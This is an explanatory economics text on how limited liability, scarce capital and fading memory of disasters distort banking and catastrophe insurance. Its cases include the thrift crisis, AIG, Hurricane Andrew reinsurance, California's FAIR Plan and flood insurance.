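Akerlof and Romer proposed that some owners were looting their thrifts. In their model, *V\** is the most that a thrift can be worth to its owners if they run it well. *M\** is the most they can take out of it now, after subtracting the expected cost of legal penalties. If *M\** is larger, the owners gain most by taking the money and letting the thrift default. The bank with assets of 100 and debts of 92, for example, is worth 8 to its owners. If lax accounting lets them report 10 of imaginary profit and pay themselves a dividend of 10, they come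 out 2 ahead without needing any luck, and the bank is left with assets of 90 and debts of 92. The owners also stop caring how the bank invests the remaining 90, so the losses to everyone else can be many times what they took.

Construction loans were one way to create the imaginary profit. A thrift would lend a developer enough to buy land, put up a building and collect a personal fee. The loan also covered the thrift's own fee, of up to 2.5 percent, and the interest for the first several years. The thrift counted its fee and the interest as income, although both came from money it had lent. Because the loan supplied the interest payments, the developer could not miss one until that money ran out, even if the building was worthless.

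At Empire Savings and Loan, near Dallas, developers and thrift owners sold similar pieces of land to one another at ever higher prices, and a friendly appraiser used those sales as evidence of the land's value. Rules limited how much a thrift could lend to one person, so Empire paid finder's fees to anyone who brought in a new "developer" with a clean financial statement.

Thrifts that investigators suspected of fraud cost the government about $54 billion, according to Akerlof and Romer, who regard the figure as a rough guide to the possible cost of looting. They also calculated that if every thrift had lost as little per dollar of assets as the mutuals did, the crisis would have cost slightly under $60 billion in 1993 money, compared with an actual cost of $140 billion. The difference includes losses from gambling and bad management as well as looting.

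Robert Hall, who commented on the paper when it appeared, thought it showed how thrifts exaggerated their income but not how much their owners took out. Managers caught up in a frenzy of bad lending might have left similar evidence. Hall found the comparison between stock thrifts and mutuals more persuasive, but was troubled that more than 8 percent of mutuals had also failed, since their structure rules out most forms of looting.

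### When bankers stood to lose more than their stake

For most of the period from the early nineteenth century to the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks bore double liability. Someone who held a share with a face value of $100 could owe up to another $100 if the bank failed. Because the rules differed between states, economists can compare banks that operated at the same time under different laws.

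Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, found that banks in states with double liability took less risk than those with ordinary limited liability. Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?*, associate the extra liability with less borrowing relative to capital, and Esty (1998) also links it to more cautious banking. But extra liability could in principle encourage risk-taking, because it protects depositors, who then have less reason to watch the bank and withdraw their money when it takes risks. Not every study of the period finds that double liability made banks safer. States also chose their own laws, so those with cautious bankers may have been more willing to adopt double liability.

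In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) avoid much of this problem by studying bankers' marriages. In New England, a husband's creditors could traditionally seize property his wife brought to the marriage. New laws protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Two bank presidents in the same state could therefore have different amounts at stake because one had married before the change and the other after it.

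Between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers had married under new laws that reduced their liability borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married under these laws may also have been younger, but age alone would not explain why the effects were strongest where the law had reduced a banker's liability most.

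Heavier liability could also have made bankers refuse good but risky loans. Koudijs and colleagues tested this on a sample of about 1,000 firms from the 1870 manufacturing census. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam power, which required a large upfront investment. It made no difference whether the local bank presidents had married before or after the laws changed. This suggests that heavier liability did not discourage such loans, but steam was only one technology, and not a new one by 1870.

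Double liability disappeared in the 1930s, when federal deposit insurance replaced it as protection for depositors. Double liability had not prevented mass bank failures in the Depression, and Grossman concludes that it did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread. A slump that ruins banks also ruins many of their shareholders, who then have little left to pay with. Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal to make shareholders pay for a company's torts would face the same problem if an accident happened during a general crash.

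### Selling cover without the money to honour it

Selling insurance against rare events can look like a steady business even when it is a gamble. Suppose a firm promises to pay 100 if an event with a yearly probability of 2 percent occurs. The expected loss is 2 a year, so an insurer that intends to pay has to charge more than 2. A seller with only 5 in assets can lose no more than 5, apart from the premium, so its expected loss is only 0.1 a year. It can charge 1.5, undercut the solvent insurer and still expect a profit.

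Like a judgment-proof driller, this seller ignores the losses it could never pay. A buyer who examined its accounts would offer very little for the promise, but buyers may trust a credit rating or expect the government to step in. Cover is then plentiful and too cheap, and sellers with enough capital lose business to those without it. The seller also has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a claim, during which it looks well run.

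Before 2008, one unit of American International Group (AIG), a giant insurer with an excellent credit rating, sold credit default swaps on a huge scale. These contracts pay the buyer if a loan or bond defaults. The law did not treat them as insurance, so the rules that make insurers hold reserves did not apply. Many of AIG's swaps covered securities built from American mortgages, and they required AIG to hand over collateral if those securities lost value or if its own credit rating fell. By September 2008 both had happened, and AIG could not find the cash for the collateral, which was due long before most of the losses it had insured were final.

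The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion on 16 September 2008, and total federal commitments later reached about $182 billion. Banks that had bought cover on the mortgage securities received full value. Heavy losses on mortgage investments elsewhere in the company also contributed to AIG's collapse. The government eventually made a profit on the rescue, but AIG had priced its swaps as if it could honour them alone, when taxpayers had in effect guaranteed them without charging a premium.

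Sellers besides AIG also charged too little. Banks created the securities AIG covered by pooling many loans and selling claims on the pool, ranked by priority of payment. The top-ranked claims lost money only if a large share of the loans defaulted together, which would normally happen only in a severe recession. Rating agencies gave many of these claims their highest grade because they seemed so unlikely to default.

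A bond's rating doesn't show the economic conditions in which it is likely to default. Of two bonds with the same 1 percent chance of default, one might fail at random and the other only in a depression. In Arrow's model, a claim costs more if it pays in years when everybody is losing money. The second bond may fail to pay in just those years, so it should offer a higher yield. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) call such securities *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, and found that many pooled securities of this kind paid investors far less than other investments that would lose money in similar conditions. Investors who looked only at ratings were in effect selling insurance against an economic catastrophe for too little. Unlike AIG's shareholders, though, they had put up the money in advance, so they bore the loss themselves.

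Pay can produce the same result even inside a firm with enough capital. In a 2005 speech, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, said that investment managers gained more from good results than they lost from bad ones, and that investors judged them against their rivals. A manager could therefore do well by taking a hidden tail risk that earned slightly more than rivals' investments in almost every year but caused a severe loss once in a long while.

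Suppose a trader sells the cover priced at 1.5 for a firm that can pay the full 100, and receives a tenth of the premium as a yearly bonus. The firm loses 0.5 a year on average. The trader earns 0.15 in each quiet year and, if the disaster comes, loses at most their job. After ten quiet years, this trader is hard to distinguish from a skilled one. Even if the firm held back the bonuses for a decade, the trader would have an 82 percent chance of collecting them all. Here the trader shifts risk onto the firm's own shareholders, who would want to stop the trade if they could see it.

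### What holds the gambling back

*Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2016) found that firms reduced the risk of their investments as they approached financial distress, whereas the option model alone would predict that they take more risk. The study used outside shocks that changed how heavily indebted firms were. The reduction was greatest among firms with short-term debt, bank loans and strict covenants, which are loan conditions that give the lender rights if the borrower's finances deteriorate. A firm that must soon renew a bank loan has good reason to avoid risks that would worry the bank.

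Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa (2019), in *In the Path of the Storm*, studied industrial firms after hurricanes had damaged their finances. Moderately distressed firms shifted risk by investing in high-risk, low-value lines of business. The most distressed firms did not, because they had broken their covenants and creditors had gained control. This fits Ohlrogge's findings on water pollution by firms in bankruptcy.

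A business with a valuable future also has something to lose that does not appear among its assets. Suppose the bank with debts of 92 has a licence and a good name that would bring its shareholders another 15 if it survived and nothing if it failed. The safe plan is then worth 23 to them and the gamble 21.5. In this example, shareholders would prefer the safe plan whenever the licence and name were worth more than 12, without any new law on liability.

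Thrifts once had a franchise of this kind, because limits on deposit interest rates protected them from competition. Akerlof and Romer argue that lifting those limits in the early 1980s removed the last of the franchise value that had discouraged looting. They also describe the banking crisis in Chile, where a fixed exchange rate allowed banks and affiliated companies to borrow dollars cheaply, lend pesos at much higher rates and book the difference as profit until the peso fell. The conservatively managed Banco del Estado and the local affiliates of foreign banks, which presumably had reputations to protect elsewhere, did not join in and stayed solvent.

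Deposit insurance removes the lender who would otherwise enforce covenants, but the insurer can enforce them instead. The FDIC insured a separate group of American savings banks that had made the same kind of fixed-rate mortgages as the thrifts. It restricted what the weak ones could do and waited for interest rates to fall. From 1981 to 1986 it spent about $7 billion on an industry with a quarter of the thrifts' assets, and Akerlof and Romer calculate that the same approach would have resolved the thrift crisis for about $28 billion. But as Hall pointed out, close supervision would also have prevented losses from incompetence, so the comparison cannot show how much of the saving came from stopping gamblers and looters.

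## Hurricanes, earthquakes, wildfires and losses that arrive together

A hurricane, earthquake or wildfire can destroy thousands of insured homes in a day, much as a shared design flaw could destroy all 1,000 factories in the earlier example. An insurer exposed to such a disaster must hold far more money than it expects to pay out, so even a well-run company may have to charge more than almost anyone will pay.

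### What it costs to keep money ready

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 homes, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a fire that costs $300,000. It expects 100 fires and $30 million of claims a year. If the fires are independent, there will be more than 127 in only about one year in 200. To cover 127 fires, the insurer needs about $8 million beyond the $30 million it expects to pay.

Investors supply that spare capital. The insurer can keep it in safe bonds, but investors usually want more than the bonds pay, because they may lose the money, pay extra tax on it or distrust the managers who hold it. If they want an extra 8 percent a year, the insurer must collect another $640,000, or $64 per home, on top of the expected loss of $3,000 per home.

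Now suppose all the homes stand in one dry canyon, where a single wildfire would destroy every one of them. Each home still has a 1 percent chance of burning, and the expected loss is still $30 million a year. But in the year of the fire the insurer owes $3 billion, so it needs $2.97 billion of spare capital. At 8 percent, that capital costs $238 million a year. The total premium is $268 million, about nine times the expected loss, and each family would pay nearly $27,000 a year to insure against a $300,000 loss.

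Most real cases fall between these extremes. If half of each home's risk came from ordinary fires and half from a wildfire that would destroy 5,000 of the homes, the premium would be about five times the expected loss. An insurer can also cover many canyons. With 100 of them in different parts of the world, it would expect to lose one a year and would lose more than four in fewer than one year in 200.

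| Homes insured | Spare capital | Yearly premium per home | Premium ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, independent fires | $8 million | $3,064 | 1.02 |
| 10,000, half the risk from one wildfire | $1.5 billion | $15,000 | 5 |
| 10,000, all burn together | $2.97 billion | $26,800 | 8.9 |
| 1 million, in 100 separate canyons | $9 billion | $3,720 | 1.24 |

A fire that would bankrupt a local insurer can be a modest risk for a global one. Insurers pass such risks on by buying insurance of their own, called reinsurance. Investors have charged several times the expected loss to take on hurricane and earthquake risk. Those who spread their money widely should accept not much more than the expected loss, because these disasters have little to do with the stock market.

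### Hurricane Andrew and the price of reinsurance

Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992 and cost insurers about $18 billion, far more than any other American disaster of the previous thirty years. At least eleven insurers failed. *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* (Froot and O'Connell, 1999) reports that by 1993 the price of reinsurance relative to expected losses was five to seven times its historical average.

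Reinsurers might have raised prices after Hurricane Andrew because they learned that hurricanes were more dangerous than they had thought, or because the storm had used up their capital and left them able to offer less cover. Froot and O'Connell distinguished between these explanations by comparing contracts for different dangers. Reinsurers learn almost nothing about earthquakes in California from a hurricane in Florida, so new information about hurricanes should raise only the price of hurricane cover. A capital shortage should raise the price of earthquake cover too, because the same capital backs both.

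A study of contracts from Guy Carpenter, the largest broker of American catastrophe reinsurance, found that the shortage mattered more than new information, which had only a small effect. With each contract's exposure taken into account, a $10 billion catastrophe raised average prices by 19 to 40 percent and cut the amount of cover insurers bought by 5 to 16 percent.

Insurers also bought surprisingly little protection against the largest disasters. Reinsurance is sold in layers. For example, an insurer might buy cover for the $100 million of losses above its first $200 million from a storm. Froot (1999), in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, examined more than 4,000 layers from 1970 to 1998. Even for a disaster that cost the industry about $8 billion, which had roughly a 9 percent chance of happening in any year, reinsurers would have paid less than 30 cents of each additional dollar of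 loss. Froot's model implies that an insurer that finds outside capital expensive should instead cover its largest possible losses first and keep the small ones.

Froot considered eight explanations for why catastrophe reinsurance cost so much and why insurers bought so little of it. Brokers' fees were too small to matter much. Moral hazard should distort the lowest layers most, yet the mark-up over expected loss was greatest on the highest layers, which were least likely to pay out. Government aid after disasters could explain why insurers bought little cover, but not why it cost so much. Froot found scarce capital and reinsurers' market power the most convincing explanations.

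The case for market power is weaker. By 1998 prices had fallen to about half their peak, although reinsurers had added little capital since 1995, and Froot suspected that the threat of new competition was the reason. But from 1993 onwards investors had put more than $7 billion into at least six new reinsurers in Bermuda, so newcomers could enter the business.

Both studies rely on estimates of expected loss, which are based on few large disasters. If the models understated these losses, the true mark-up was smaller than it appeared. But that would not explain why prices rose and then fell so sharply, because a few years without a large disaster provide little evidence about how likely one is.

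The price of reinsurance still rises sharply at times, as it did between 2018 and 2023, when it roughly doubled. *Property Insurance and Disaster Risk* (Keys and Mulder, 2024) uses mortgage payment records to show that insurers passed much of this increase on to American homeowners in risky places.

### Why insurers do not save for the worst year

The canyon insurer needs access to a large sum from the day it sells its first policy, because building up a fund during the quiet years would take too long. Saving $3 billion from $30 million a year would take a century, ignoring interest, and there is almost a 10 percent chance that the fire would come in the first decade.

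The economists Dwight Jaffee and Thomas Russell argued in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks* that American institutions also discouraged insurers from holding such a sum. Accounting rules did not let insurers reserve money for a disaster that had not yet happened, and any money they kept for one was taxed as profit. Large cash holdings also attracted takeover bids, and a buyer could spend the money on something else.

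Tax Notes' *CRS Analyzes Catastrophic Risk Insurance Reserves Deduction* describes bills introduced in Congress in the 2000s to let insurers deduct catastrophe reserves from their taxable income. A deduction would make it cheaper to build reserves, but insurers could also use it to postpone tax on ordinary profits, and it would not help an insurer hit by a disaster before it had built up reserves.

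Jaffee and Russell (2005), in *Should Governments Provide Catastrophe Insurance?*, pointed out that the insurance industry as a whole had plenty of money. A once-a-century flood that did $50 billion of damage would have an expected cost of $500 million a year, and American property insurers then had about $400 billion of capital. Yet insurers had repeatedly sold disaster cover, often very cheaply, until a disaster happened, and then stopped selling it. Jaffee and Russell suspected that insurers stopped out of something close to panic. They proposed that the federal government lend to insurers at market rates after a disaster, as central banks lend to banks, until the insurers could raise new capital.

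Insurers may also fail to share risks that they could bear together. Suppose each of several regions has a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster, and each has one insurer with $4 billion. An insurer that covers only its own region has a 1 percent chance of failing. If two insurers swap half their risks, either disaster costs each of them $5 billion and ruins both, so each insurer's chance of failing rises to about 2 percent. If three insurers share equally, one disaster costs each of them $3.3 billion and all three survive. They fail only if two disasters happen in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.03 percent.

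No two insurers would start such a swap, even though all three would be much safer if they joined at once. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden call this a nondiversification trap in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*. In their model, it can arise when extreme losses are fairly likely and insurers have limited liability. Shareholders of the one-region insurer lose at most $4 billion of a $10 billion disaster, so much of the benefit of sharing goes to policyholders. A central agency could help by bringing in enough insurers together. The model shows that a trap is possible, but not how often one occurs. Large reinsurers already pool risks worldwide.

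### Northridge and the California Earthquake Authority

In January 1994 an earthquake centred on Northridge, in Los Angeles, cost insurers about $13 billion. California required any company that sold home insurance to offer earthquake cover too, so a company that didn't want to cover earthquakes had to stop selling home insurance. According to Reimer's synopsis of Jaffee and Russell's article, 93 percent of insurers either left the market or strictly limited what they sold.

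In 1996 the state created the California Earthquake Authority to take over the risk. The authority sells basic earthquake policies with large deductibles through ordinary insurers. Its funding comes from premiums, insurers' contributions and reinsurance, not from taxpayers. If an earthquake used up those funds, the authority could pay claimants only part of what it owed them. The state got home insurance back on sale partly by limiting how much anyone had promised to pay after an earthquake.

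The authority needed reinsurance and at first planned to raise the money from bond investors. Just before it signed, National Indemnity, a subsidiary of Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, offered it $1.05 billion of cover over four years at a lower price. A modelling firm put the chance of a claim at 1.7 percent a year. The premium averaged $113 million a year, or 6.3 times the expected loss.

Berkshire stood to lose about $600 million after premiums, and had a 93 percent chance of keeping more than $400 million. On the first trading day after the announcement, its market value rose almost $300 million more than the broad stock market would have implied. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors thought the price more than covered the risk. Buffett told shareholders that no other company could offer cover on such a scale. Froot noted that Berkshire's large balance sheet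 would not give it this advantage if its rivals could raise capital easily.

Most Californian homes still have no earthquake cover, partly because of how households judge rare dangers. Only 2.9 percent of policies in the state's dwelling fire market, which includes many rented homes, came with earthquake cover (California Department of Insurance, 2026).

### How a catastrophe bond works

A catastrophe bond lets an insurer raise money from investors outside the insurance industry, who earn a high yield but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. USAA, which insures American military families and had lost $620 million in Hurricane Andrew, used one of the first in 1997.

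1. A separate company in the Cayman Islands, Residential Re, promised to pay 80 percent of USAA's losses between $1 billion and $1.5 billion from a single severe hurricane. The most it could owe was $400 million.
2. Residential Re sold notes to investors and set aside $400 million of the proceeds as collateral.
3. USAA paid Residential Re a premium. Investors received a standard interest rate plus 5.76 percent a year on the money they had put at risk.
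4. If no such hurricane came within the year, investors got their money back. If one did, Residential Re would use the collateral to pay USAA.

A model estimated the chance of any payment to USAA at 0.97 percent and the expected loss at 0.63 percent of the money at risk. Investors earned 9.1 times the expected loss. They asked for about three times as many notes as were on sale, and the yield soon fell to between 4 and 5 percent. USAA, unlike the buyers of AIG's swaps, did not have to trust the seller to find the money later.

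That security is expensive because catastrophe bonds need a dollar of collateral for every dollar of cover. The insurer of 100 canyons promises up to $300 billion of cover but holds $12 billion, including its expected losses. Catastrophe bonds for the same cover would tie up the full $300 billion. Lakdawalla and Zanjani argue that the bonds are most useful for buyers who would suffer most if an ordinary insurer defaulted.

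Annual sales of catastrophe bonds were only about $1 billion in 2005. By the end of 2025, investors held roughly $60 billion of them. New bonds in recent years have typically paid two to four times their expected loss, on top of the return on safe assets. The multiple was 9.1 for the 1997 bond, but part of the difference arises because that bond covered a layer of losses unlikely to be reached, and mark-ups are usually highest on such layers.

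Catastrophe bonds also work better for risks that investors think they understand. In August 2018 PG&E used one to obtain $200 million of wildfire cover. The Camp Fire broke out three months later, and the investors lost all the money they had put into the bond. Investors with varied portfolios could bear the loss, but it gave them a reason to distrust wildfire models and demand higher yields.

### The Los Angeles fires and the insurer of last resort

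The Eaton and Palisades fires, which burned at the same time on opposite sides of Los Angeles in January 2025, destroyed more than 16,000 buildings and caused about $40 billion in insured losses. Several insurers had already been reducing their business in California. State Farm, the state's largest home insurer, had stopped accepting new customers in 2023 and had since declined to renew many policies in Pacific Palisades, one of the places that burned.

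Homeowners whom private insurers refuse can turn to the FAIR Plan, which California set up in 1968. All the state's property insurers jointly own it and share its losses. Its basic policy covers fire but not theft or liability, so a household usually needs a second policy. The FAIR Plan cannot refuse a home on the grounds that it already insures too many nearby. Its president, Victoria Roach, told legislators, "We don't manage our exposure," according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawmakers call for expanding California FAIR insurance plan*.

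The properties that private insurers most want to avoid therefore end up with one insurer. The FAIR Plan's total exposure, the most it could owe if every insured property burned, reached $724 billion in December 2025, according to the California Assembly Insurance Committee. This was 230 percent more than in September 2022. *Luxury Homes Are Raising Risks for California FAIR Plan* (Woody, 2026) reports that nine zip codes, out of more than 1,700, accounted for $44 billion. A fire that destroyed a tenth of the insured property in those zip codes would cost $4.4 billion. The plan wrote only $1.93 billion of premiums across the state in the year to September 2025, according to its *Key Statistics & Data*.

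The 2025 fires cost the FAIR Plan about $4 billion, and it had to demand $1 billion from its member insurers, its first such demand in three decades. A company with a tenth of the market owed about $100 million, half of which it could recover from its customers with the state's approval. Because each insurer's share depends on its sales in California, a company can reduce its future bills by selling less there. Stanford's *Interactive Maps* mentions this concern. If companies do sell less, more homes will end up in the FAIR Plan, and the remaining insurers will face larger bills.

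The plan also moves costs between households. Woody describes a study by Nancy Wallace, a finance professor at Berkeley, which found that exposure was disproportionately in wealthy areas, while premiums were a heavier burden for middle-income households. Some owners in moderate-risk areas in effect subsidise the insurance of expensive homes in dangerous areas.

### Did price controls drive insurers out?

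Many insurers and economists blame California's rules more than its fires for insurers dropping homes. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, insurers need the state's approval before they change their rates. Until the end of 2024, they also had to base wildfire charges on average losses over at least the previous twenty years, and could not include the cost of reinsurance. If the expected wildfire loss on a home rose steadily from $1,000 to $2,000 over twenty years, the average would be $1,500, a quarter below the current expected loss. An insurer that cannot charge enough for a home has good reason to drop it, even if the owner would pay more.

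Other states provide some evidence for this view. Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2022) found in *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* that premiums responded less to past losses in states with tight rate regulation. Insurers partly made up for this by raising premiums in states with looser rules, so households there helped pay for disasters elsewhere. Jaffee and Russell cite figures showing that Hurricane Andrew cost Florida insurers about ten years of earnings and that four hurricanes in 2004 cost them another eleven, which suggests premiums there had been too low as well.

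Regulation of household premiums cannot explain why reinsurance is expensive, since reinsurers can set their own prices. Froot's account of price controls explains only why insurers buy less of it. In his account, insurers that cannot earn enough from customers save money by cutting reinsurance, which makes them more likely to fail. Loose supervision can also make insurers more likely to fail. In Florida, Sastry, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2023) found in *When Insurers Exit* that established companies left risky areas and less diversified companies with less capital replaced them. About a fifth of the newcomers became insolvent.

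In *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?* (2024), Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues compared Californian insurers' pricing rules with detailed estimates of wildfire risk for individual properties. Companies with cruder measures of risk charged more in dangerous areas or stayed out of them. These companies tend to attract the homes that better-informed rivals have priced high, so they have to charge extra to protect themselves. They would still have this disadvantage if prices were allowed to rise.

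California is now testing the arguments against its old rules by relaxing them. Since the end of 2024, insurers have been able to use forward-looking wildfire models and include reinsurance costs in their rates. In return, most must promise to expand in fire-prone areas until their share of the home insurance market there is at least 85 percent of their statewide share. An insurer with 10 percent of the state's market would thus aim for at least 8.5 percent in those areas.

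By August 2026, eleven groups of home insurers had committed to stay and grow, according to the California Department of Insurance's *FAIR Plan growth slows below 2%* (2026). The FAIR Plan added 12,305 policies in the second quarter of that year. It had added 35,000 to 50,000 a quarter from 2024 to September 2025, according to the department's *Momentum continues to build under Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara's Sustainable Insurance Strategy* (2026). Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, has argued that the new rules bring large price rises and few new policies. The FAIR Plan is still growing, by the department's figures, and some of the insurers' commitments still await approval.

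Homeowners are paying more. State Farm raised its home insurance rates by 17 percent after the fires, and FAIR Plan rates rose by an average of 29.1 percent in October 2026, according to CBS News' *California FAIR Plan rates jump nearly 30%* (2026). Rosanes (2026) reports in *California's homeowners insurance market is now 15% nonstandard* that the FAIR Plan and surplus lines insurers, which can set rates without the state's approval, together hold 15 percent of the home insurance market. The surplus lines sales suggest that some homes the standard companies reject are insurable at a high enough price. It is hard to tell how much of the recent improvement came from the new rules, because reinsurance prices were falling worldwide at the same time and would have made Californian homes cheaper to cover anyway.

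## Flood insurance, bank lending and how the sense of danger fades

The market for a disaster risk can also fail because people stop believing in the danger. A homeowner who thinks a flood will never come has no reason to buy insurance, even from a sound insurer at a fair price. A banker who thinks the same about a financial crisis will lend too cheaply. Both tend to take the danger seriously just after a disaster and less seriously each year after that, even if the danger has not changed.

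### Disaster myopia in international lending

In the 1970s large banks lent heavily to a handful of developing countries. By December 1982, four months into a debt crisis, nine of the largest American banks had claims on Brazil worth an average of 49 percent of their capital and on Mexico worth another 45 percent. A total default by borrowers in those two countries would have wiped out nearly all of that capital.

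Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, argued that the banks had let this happen because people systematically underestimate the probability of rare, very damaging shocks. They called this disaster myopia and traced it to two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so their estimate falls as the last disaster recedes into the past. Once the estimate drops below some low threshold, they treat it as zero.

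As with the factory that goes thirty years without an accident, experience corrects the mistake slowly. The table gives the chance of seeing no disaster over different periods, if each year is independent of the others:

| Yearly chance of disaster | None in 10 years | None in 20 years | None in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 66% | 44% | 29% |
| 1 in 50 | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 82% | 74% |

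A banker has a two-in-three chance of going through a twenty-year career without experiencing a 1-in-50-year crisis, and a family with a thirty-year mortgage has about a three-in-four chance of not experiencing a 1-in-100-year flood during the loan.

Competition also discourages banks from charging for the risk of rare crises. Suppose a crisis with a 2 percent yearly chance would destroy half the value of a bank's foreign loans. The expected loss is 1 percent of the loans each year, so a prudent bank adds a percentage point to its interest rate. A bank that has forgotten about crises charges less and wins the customers. The prudent bank will probably lose business for decades before a crisis occurs, and by then it may have left the market or copied its rivals.

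The sense of danger has often faded in foreign lending. Hardly any of some 800 foreign bonds sold in the United States in the 1920s ran into trouble before 1930, but 84 percent of the bonds issued in that period were in some degree of default by 1937. Four decades later, most of the bankers who remembered this had retired. Citibank lost only 0.29 percent a year on its foreign loans between 1971 and 1980, compared with 0.70 percent on domestic ones, so foreign lending looked safer.

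Banks also expected to get their money out in time because many of their loans were short-term. One well-informed bank can do that by refusing to renew its loans, but a debtor country can't repay all its lenders at once. Guttentag and Herring observed that many banks were still making new short-term loans just before the 1982 crisis, when signs of trouble were already visible. They attributed this partly to people's reluctance to accept evidence against a large bet they have made.

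### American flood insurance after a flood

Standard American home insurance excludes floods. Private insurers long considered the risk uninsurable, partly because they lacked accurate flood maps and so feared that only owners of the most flood-prone homes would buy coverage. In 1968 Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) now runs. Private companies sell most of its policies for a fee, but the government sets the prices and pays the claims. A policy lasts one year and covers up to $250,000 of damage to a home's structure.

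The programme is a good place to study disaster myopia because its prices hardly respond to floods. Residents of a town that floods this year pay almost the same premiums next year, so a jump in sales reflects a change in demand rather than price.

In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) combined records of all flood policies with data on 643 floods that led to presidential disaster declarations between 1990 and 2007. Gallagher tracked the number of policies per person in each community, controlling for lasting differences between communities and for anything that affected a whole state in a given year. This number showed no trend before a flood, rose by 8 percent in the year of the flood, and was 9 percent above its starting point a year later. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect.

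In a town with 1,000 policies, the jump adds only about 90, so most uninsured families stay uninsured even soon after a flood.

The increase also appeared in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had. There it was about a third as large and lasted around six years. Within a television market, distance from the flood made no difference. Local stations in markets with a major flood ran more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere.

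Many people who buy flood insurance soon drop it. Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, tracked every new policy from 2001 to 2009. Of the 841,000 policies that began in 2001, 73 percent were still in force after one year, 49 percent after two and 20 percent after eight. The median tenure for policies issued up to 2006 was between two and four years. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the number of policies rose by 14.3 percent in one year, but people who bought policies in 2006 dropped them about as fast as earlier buyers had.

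Some policies lapse because their owners move. But between a fifth and a third of new policies lapsed within their first year, while only about 16 percent of Americans had moved in the past year and the median American had lived in the same home for five to six years. This comparison is rough, because the moving figures cover all residents and the lapse figures cover only new policyholders, some of whom had just bought their homes.

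Resources' *Who Holds on to Their Flood Insurance* reports a more reassuring figure: close to 30 percent of the policies in force in 2012 had been running for more than six years. The two findings are compatible because a count of existing policies includes long-term customers who have built up over many years, but leaves out most of the people who bought policies and quickly cancelled them.

### House prices and the stock market

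If buyers took flood risk into account, a house in a flood zone would sell for less than a similar house on higher ground. Bin and Landry (2013), in *Changes in implicit flood risk premiums*, looked for this discount in Pitt County, North Carolina. They found none before Hurricane Fran in 1996. After Fran, homes in the flood zone sold for 5.7 percent less, and after Hurricane Floyd in 1999 for 8.8 percent less, or $17,600 on a $200,000 house. The discount shrank over the following years without a serious flood and had essentially vanished five or six years after Floyd.

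One county is a small sample, but Bakkensen, Ding and Ma describe similar results elsewhere. In Dougherty County, Georgia, the discount that followed a 1994 flood disappeared within four to six years. A flood can lower prices by damaging houses as well as by frightening buyers, but damage can't explain what happened in another county, where the prices of flood-zone homes fell 19 percent relative to others after a disaster narrowly missed the county.

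Financial losses seem to stay with people for longer. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel used surveys of American households from 1964 to 2007 to compare people who had lived through different markets. Those who had experienced higher stock returns during their lives were more willing to take financial risks and more likely to own stocks, and if they owned stocks, they put more of their money into them. Recent returns had the most influence, but returns from decades earlier still had some.

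Their estimates can be used to predict how the crash of 2008 affected stock ownership. American stocks returned about −36 percent after inflation that year, 44 points below the long-run average. The year makes up 6.7 percent of a 30-year-old's weighted experience, so it lowered the return that person had experienced by about 3 percentage points. The share of 30-year-olds who own stocks is therefore predicted to fall by 6 points, from around 20 percent. For 60-year-olds, who had lived through many more years of returns, the predicted fall is about 3 points. The weight of 2008 drops to 3.8 percent when the younger investor reaches 40 and to 1.7 percent at 60.

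Lost wealth does not seem to be the only reason people avoid stocks after living through a crash. Malmendier and Nagel controlled for wealth and income, and found that bad stock returns made people less willing to invest in stocks but not bonds, while bad bond returns did the reverse. A loss of wealth should have reduced investment in both. They could not tell whether experience changes what people expect or how much risk they are willing to take, and only a change in expectations would count as disaster myopia.

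### Stress tests based on a calm decade

Before the 2008 crisis, many professional risk managers didn't use the long records they had, despite strong reasons to. Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, examined stress tests, in which a bank estimates what it would lose in a bad scenario. His paper *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009) argued that banks had built their models mainly on data from the preceding decade, which was unusually calm. British economic growth had varied four times as much over the long run as it did between 1998 and 2007, and unemployment five times as much.

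British rules required banks to simulate a once-in-25-years shock. In the worst of the 25 years before 2007, the economy shrank by 1.4 percent. In records going back to 1857, the average 1-in-25-year shock was a fall of 3.8 percent. A bank using only those 25 years could follow the rule and still prepare for a recession less than half as deep as it should have expected.

The error was largest for the rarest events. Haldane calculated what a firm would have charged in 2007 to insure investors against a fall in British share prices if it had relied only on data from the calm decade. Cover against any fall from the current level would have been underpriced by about 45 percent. Cover that paid only if prices fell by more than half would have been underpriced by about 90 percent.

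Haldane also reported a different explanation, from a banker. At a meeting before the crisis, regulators asked why banks tested only mild scenarios, and the banker replied that nobody had any incentive to run severe ones. In a severe crisis, the people running the tests would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs whatever they had predicted, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway. On this account, bankers remembered the danger but ignored it because other people would bear most of the loss.

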